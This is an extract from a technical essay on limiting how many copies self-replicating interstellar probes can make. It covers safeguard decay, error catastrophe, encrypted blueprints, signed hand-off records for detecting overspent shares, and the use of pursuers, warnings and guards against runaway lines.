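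In microbes, selection can begin earlier because the safeguard itself slows growth. *Genetically stable kill-switch using "demon and angel" expression construct of essential genes* explains that kill switches leak some toxin even when off, so mutants with broken switches outgrow the rest. Lamb and colleagues found an extreme case in yeast with one set of chromosomes. Just after the engineers installed the switch, the cells did not grow without camphor, but by the time of the escape test, nearly every cell in most strains had escaped. They had lost the switch while growing with camphor, when it should have had no effect. Strains with two sets of chromosomes had escape rates of 8.3 and 36 per million.

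Gallagher and colleagues' strains grew almost as fast as ordinary bacteria, and their escape rates stayed stable for 110 generations. Selection thus favors escape much less when a safeguard barely slows growth.

Probes with shares have another advantage over microbes. If a probe lost one of several safeguards and copied slightly faster as a result, its share would stay the same, so its line would not grow larger. Under a living cap, however, lines that replaced dead probes faster could take places from others for as long as the fleet lasted.

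### Whether faulty probes would die out

Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that errors would end the expansion rather than make it run out of control. These are manufacturing errors, so the argument applies even if the data in the probe's computer never changes. Slightly inaccurate machines build slightly worse machines, which build worse ones still, until a probe can no longer copy itself. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. They once feared it could happen to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, because ribosomes are partly made of proteins. Their models showed that errors build up only if accuracy is below a threshold, and living cells normally stay above it.

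Kowald illustrates the argument with a deliberately simple model. After *n* generations, a probe's quality S and the time T that it needs to build a copy are

S(*n*) = *q*^*n* and T(*n*) = *k*/(S(*n*) − S_d).

Here *q* is the fraction of quality that survives each replication, *k* sets the overall speed, and S_d is the quality at which copying stops. Kowald sets *q* to 0.95, S_d to 0.1 and the first copying time to 500 years. Copying then ends after 45 generations, so with stars 5 light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. They take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

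This decay would be a poor substitute for a copy limit. A sphere of that radius contains only about 190,000 stars, so a fleet that placed one probe at each star would stop far below the cap. But if the probes stayed where material was plentiful and each built just two copies, 45 generations would produce 70 trillion probes, 512 times the cap (own calculation). The model also gives every line the same rate of decay. If some lines decayed more slowly, they would produce more descendants, so the decay would be least effective against the lines that multiplied most.

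Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would want one. Higher accuracy requires more inspection and equipment, which slows copying. Makers who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. That may be true of many civilisations, but makers who plan for one probe per star have already chosen a project that will outlast them.

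Ellery replies that error-correcting codes and a generation limit would prevent the catastrophe, and that precise measurement and calibration would keep manufacturing accurate. Only the manufacturing point answers Kowald, because codes protect information, not machine parts. That point is plausible, though Ellery does not develop it. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* notes that physicists define the metre and the second by the speed of light and the frequency of caesium atoms. A probe could check its tools against those constants at every star instead of against inherited tools.

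### Errors that destroy the blueprint

Another approach is to make every inherited error fatal. In 1999 and 2000, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and its partners drew up safety guidelines for molecular machines, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces. The guidelines call for error-free copying and a limit on proliferation, and recommend that a self-replicating device encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error randomises it. With a suitable cipher, one wrong bit in the encrypted version turns the decrypted blueprint into nonsense, so the daughter has no usable instructions when it might otherwise have had slightly altered ones. Ellery and Eiben consider a similar option, a design so brittle that every mutation stops it from working.

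Encryption would waste many daughters if copying were inaccurate. For a blueprint of a billion bits, an error rate of 10^−9 per bit would ruin 63 per cent of copies, while a rate of 10^−15 would ruin one in a million (own calculation). The makers should therefore combine encryption with an error-correcting code. The probe would use the code to repair the encrypted blueprint, and encryption would ruin any blueprint that the code repaired wrongly.

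This would block one important route to an inherited rule failure, but not all of them. An error may still occur in the decrypted instructions while they are in working memory, or in the tool that builds the checking circuit. A fault might also make a probe skip decryption and copy its parent's working memory directly.

### Preserving instructions for millions of years

Digital error correction might preserve a probe's instructions almost indefinitely, as the example of seven copies of a share suggests. The probe would have to replace worn-out memory before too many copies failed, and store the copies far enough apart that one accident could not destroy most of them. This is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary copying errors must eventually make some probes break the rules.

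Ellery and Eiben are more cautious. They think codes slow evolution without ending it, and that errors will arise eventually if the population grows large enough. They also warn that partial control is more dangerous than none, because it gives an illusion of control. For stored instructions, their own target of 10^−15 errors per bit suggests that errors could be delayed for a very long time. Their warning applies better to the hardware that carries out the instructions, which each parent must build from local rock.

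Accurate copying also preserves the makers' mistakes. If the original program skips the share check under some rare combination of events, every probe will have the same flaw, and majority voting will preserve it. Independently written versions of the check would help, as long as their programmers did not make the same mistake.

Testing could not show that such flaws are rare enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 7 × 10^−14 per build, the makers would have to observe about 41 trillion builds, or 300 complete fleets, without a failure (own calculation). Bisson (2025) writes in *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* that an escape rate of zero may be impossible to attain or assure for engineered microbes. Lamb and colleagues found that some escapers took almost three days to become noticeable, so the measured rate depends on how long the test runs. The makers could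 simulate a probe's program trillions of times, or prove mathematically that it always checks the share, but neither method would cover a circuit that a distant descendant builds incorrectly.

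## Detecting and containing a breach

Some breaches will get past every safeguard, so the makers also need a way to find overspent shares and stop the probes using them. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) distinguishes two ways to deal with faulty machines in a network. Designers can add enough redundancy that the faults do no harm, or they can let the faults happen and then produce undeniable evidence against the machines responsible. The second approach needs fewer sound machines. According to *TNIC* (2025), one is enough to detect a fault, whereas voting needs more than two-thirds of the voters to be sound. But detection doesn't stop a fault from taking effect, so by the time a breach is detected, the extra probe already exists.

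### Claim, carry and check

Li and colleagues (2013), in *To lie or to comply*, designed a way to catch overspending without a central count. It is meant for the same kind of network as Spray and Wait, where nodes are usually out of range of one another. An attacker can clog such a network by sending too many messages, so each node has a limit on how many it may create in a given period, and another on how many copies of each message it may send. Nobody is in a position to count what a node sends, because the recipients are scattered. Li and colleagues therefore make each node count for itself:

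1. With everything it sends, a node includes a signed claim giving its running count.
2. The recipient keeps the claim and carries it around.
3. When two nodes meet, they compare the claims they carry.
4. If two claims from the same sender give the same count for different items, the sender has broken its limit, and its own signatures prove it.

Suppose the limit is three and a node sends four messages. If the node honestly numbers the last one "four", the recipient will refuse it. To get all four accepted, the node can use only the numbers one, two and three, so by the pigeonhole principle it must use at least one of them more than once.

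The principle guarantees that a cheat leaves conflicting claims, but the cheat is detected only if someone compares them. Li and colleagues analysed the probability of detection and tested the scheme in simulations that replayed traces of contacts between nodes. Chance meetings would work badly for probes, because two daughters of the same parent fly outward and may never come near each other again. Probes would instead have to send their claims by radio to archives at other stars. If there were 10,000 archives and each claim went to 100 of them at random, at least one archive would receive both conflicting claims 63 per cent of the time. With 215 archives per claim, the figure would be 99 per cent (own calculation).

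### Signed records of hand-offs

In a probe fleet, the claim would be a signed record of each hand-off, naming the daughter, its destination and the numbered units it receives. A parent that holds units 1 to 1,024 may give away at most 1,023 of them. If its records list each of the 1,024 units once, the parent has kept none for itself. If they add up to more than 1,024, at least one unit must appear in two records. Usually the overlap would appear much sooner, because a parent that gives away units 513 to 1,024 and fails to deduct them from its own holding will give away some of the same units at its next hand-off.

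The records also help locate the fault. Each probe carries the records of all its ancestors' hand-offs, back to the first probe. If two probes hold the same unit, their records agree up to the ancestor where the unit was duplicated, then differ. Twins are harder to catch because they start with identical records. Their records don't conflict until they report landing at different stars or sign different hand-offs, so every probe should report where it has landed.

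Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, prove which faults a network can detect from signed messages alone. It can detect a commission fault, in which a machine sends something no correctly working machine would send, such as two records for one unit. It can also detect an omission fault, in which a machine fails to send something it should, but the evidence is weaker. The missing message may still arrive, so silence is not self-contained proof unless the network has known limits on delay.

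Some faults can be detected but not traced to a particular machine. In one of Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's examples, two machines each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and reports 23. At least one of the three must be faulty, but the recipient of the report can't tell which. An archive would have the same problem if it knew that a line had outgrown its share but lacked the records of some hand-offs.

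Other faults leave no trace in the messages, and these are the most dangerous for probes. *GeoShield* (2025), which deals with computers that control physical equipment, counts a compromised machine as correct if everything the other machines can observe about it looks right, arguing that such a machine does no harm. But a probe can do harm by building a copy without issuing a record of it. A rule failure could easily cause this, since a fault that skips the share check may skip the record too. To detect the copy, another probe would have to visit the star and find a machine with no valid chain of records.

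If up to 100 machines may be faulty, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's results imply that detecting commission faults takes at most 102 messages for each one the network would otherwise send, and detecting omission faults takes at most 304. A probe that makes one hand-off every 500 years could handle either number. However, Ellery and Eiben recommend removing the transmitters that lunar replicators could use to communicate, so that the machines cannot pool their computing power. Probes built that way could not compare records. A transmitter that sends only records in a fixed format might be an acceptable compromise.

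### How long detection takes

Suppose that probes A and B are *d* light-years apart and sign conflicting records in the same year. Nobody can detect the conflict until both records reach the same point. That point's distances from A and B add up to at least *d*, so at least one record must travel *d*/2 light-years or more. Detection therefore takes at least *d*/2 years, and only an archive exactly halfway between A and B can detect the conflict that soon. The archive's alarm takes another *d*/2 years to reach A and B, so they don't learn of the conflict until *d* years after signing.

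If B signs its record *s* years after A, and *s* is less than *d*, the breach can be detected no sooner than (*d* − *s*)/2 years after B's record (own calculation). When one parent gives the same unit away twice, both records start from the same star, so an archive ten light-years away would have both within ten years of the second hand-off.

Obedient probes can sometimes repair a duplication completely. Suppose twins, each holding the same 1,024 units, land 1,000 light-years apart in the same year and report their landings. Each twin receives the other's report 1,000 years later, when each line has four probes with 256 units each. Under a rule fixed before launch, the line whose star comes later in the makers' catalogue loses all permission to copy. Each of the four probes in the other line gives up one unit to offset the four extra probes. The two lines can then total at most 4 + 4 × 255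 = 1,024 probes, so the cap holds.

This repair works as long as the two lines have not already built more than 1,024 probes between them, so they can be up to 4,500 light-years apart if the probes in each line stay close together. Larger shares leave more time because they take longer to use up. Twins of the first daughter, with 2^36 units each, could be 17,500 light-years apart (own calculation). Early duplications threaten the cap most, but they are also the easiest to reverse. But the repair depends on probes following their rules, and a line with a rule failure will keep copying regardless of what the records show.

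### Catching a line that has left

Suppose that such a line leaves a star at speed *v*, and a pursuer leaves the same star T years later at speed *u*. After *t* years the line has travelled *vt* and the pursuer *u*(*t* − T). The distances are equal when

*t* = *u*T/(*u* − *v*),

and if *u* is not greater than *v*, the pursuer never catches up. The table assumes that the line travels at a tenth of the speed of light and has a head start of 1,000 years (own calculation).

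| Speed of the pursuer | Years until it catches the line | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* or less | never | none |
| 0.11*c* | 11,000 | 1,100 light-years |
| 0.2*c* | 2,000 | 200 light-years |
| 0.5*c* | 1,250 | 125 light-years |
| *c* (a radio warning) | 1,111 | 111 light-years |

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives an equivalent condition for rival groups of settlers, who may gain by waiting for faster ships. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) discusses the risk that a better ship overtakes an earlier one, and notes that speeds cannot keep doubling as they approach the speed of light. Makers who want to be able to catch a runaway line should therefore give ordinary probes a slower drive than the fastest they know how to build.

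A pursuer with the same drive as the probes it chases would struggle to contain them. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* makes this point about mutant probes that prey on healthy ones. It assumes that one probe can attack another only at a star, since a chase through empty space at a tenth of light speed is hardly practical. Both predators and prey must stop to copy themselves. Predators that stopped less often could catch up, but only in one direction, while the prey spread in all the others.

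The same geometry hinders pursuers sent by the makers. If the runaway line doubles every 500 years, it has 16 probes by the time a pursuer at 0.2*c* reaches the first of them, and about 4.2 million if the pursuer travels at only 0.11*c* (own calculation). Finding the last few may take longest. In the simulations in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, probes took disproportionately long to reach the final unvisited stars, even though each knew instantly where all the others had been and were going. Real pursuers would have to rely on old reports while their targets multiplied.

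### Warning the probes ahead

A radio warning can overtake the line and alert obedient probes further out. If it leaves T years after the line does, it reaches a probe *x* light-years away after T + *x* years. The line arrives after *x*/*v* years, where *v* is a fraction of light speed. The warned probe therefore has

*x*(1/*v* − 1) − T

years to prepare. With *v* = 0.1 and T = 1,000, that is 9*x* − 1,000. A probe 200 light-years away has 800 years, and one 1,000 light-years away has 8,000 (own calculation). At 200 light-years, the pursuer in the table would only just be arriving along with the line.

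It is less clear how a warned probe could use the time. Sandberg assumes that nobody would invade an occupied system, because the occupants could destroy its resources first, leaving the invader with a loss. But destroying the resources requires technology that can turn matter into energy, which is far beyond anything in Freitas's design, and a faulty probe may not weigh gains against losses. A warned probe would probably need machines that can disable the newcomers before they build a factory.

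Warnings also help only where probes that still obey the limit can receive them. Such probes surround a line that breaks away deep inside the settled region. At the frontier, a breakaway line has only unvisited stars ahead of it, so the makers have to rely on pursuit.

### Whether guards count towards the cap

Guards that cannot copy themselves need no share of the copy limit, though a limit on the total mass of spacecraft would have to include them. Ordinary factories would build them. If a thousand factories each built one guard every 500 years, and a line that started from one probe doubled every 500 years, the guards would outnumber the probes for the first 13 doublings, or 6,500 years (own calculation). By the 14th doubling the probes would outnumber the guards, and their lead would keep growing.

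Dismantling each probe's shipbuilding machinery when its share falls to 1 removes most of the risk of a late rule failure, but it also leaves a completed fleet unable to build guards. The makers would have to station guards in advance or keep some factories running.

Guards that can copy themselves must count towards the same cap. Otherwise the makers would have added a second replicating fleet with no limit, built to attack other probes. Suppose they reserve 1 per cent of the 2^37 units for guards, in lots of 1,024. This would supply about 1.3 million guard stations, each responsible for some 102,000 stars within about 180 light-years. An alarm would reach the station within 180 years, and a guard travelling at 0.2*c* would need up to 900 more to arrive (own calculation). By then the runaway line would have four or five probes. However, this arrangement requires 1.3 million working factories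 with unused permission to copy, and each of them could have a rule failure of its own.

Guards can also attack the wrong target. Two conflicting signatures are good evidence of a breach, but a line that issues no records leaves no signatures to compare. A guard would have to treat a missing or invalid chain of records as proof, and it could not tell such a line from a healthy probe with a damaged memory.

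### Predators and prey

The closest thing to a simulation of guards comes from the debate about extraterrestrials. Some astronomers have suggested that we see no probes because mutants evolved to eat the rest. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this idea on a network of star systems, with probes migrating between them. Apart from migration and a ceiling on the prey's numbers, the model uses the Lotka–Volterra equations from ecology:

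d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* and d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*.

Here *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ, while β and δ set how much each encounter reduces the prey population and increases the predator population. The two populations rise and fall in cycles because predators starve when prey become scarce, which lets the prey recover. Forgan found that large numbers of prey survived, so predation does not explain why we see no probes.

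This is discouraging for a fleet's makers because a runaway line would be the prey. In the basic equations, the prey population averages γ/δ over a cycle, however fast the prey copy (own calculation). Longer-lived guards would lower that average, but never to zero. The comparison is limited, though, because Forgan's predators arise by mutation and live off their prey, while guards could arrive in large numbers, respond to warnings and keep working when no targets were left.

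*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* objects that predatory mutant probes could still mine asteroids, so they would not starve. When the predators' equation includes a term for raw materials, the original probes die out and the predators multiply about as fast as the originals would have alone. Guard probes that could mine asteroids would therefore eliminate a runaway line and then multiply out of control themselves, unless their own shares of the copy limit stopped them.

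Guards built only from the parts of captured probes would avoid that danger, but the cycles would return. The paper mentions a relevant flaw in the equations, which let a population fall to a tiny fraction of one individual and then recover. A real line of probes would die out once it fell below one.
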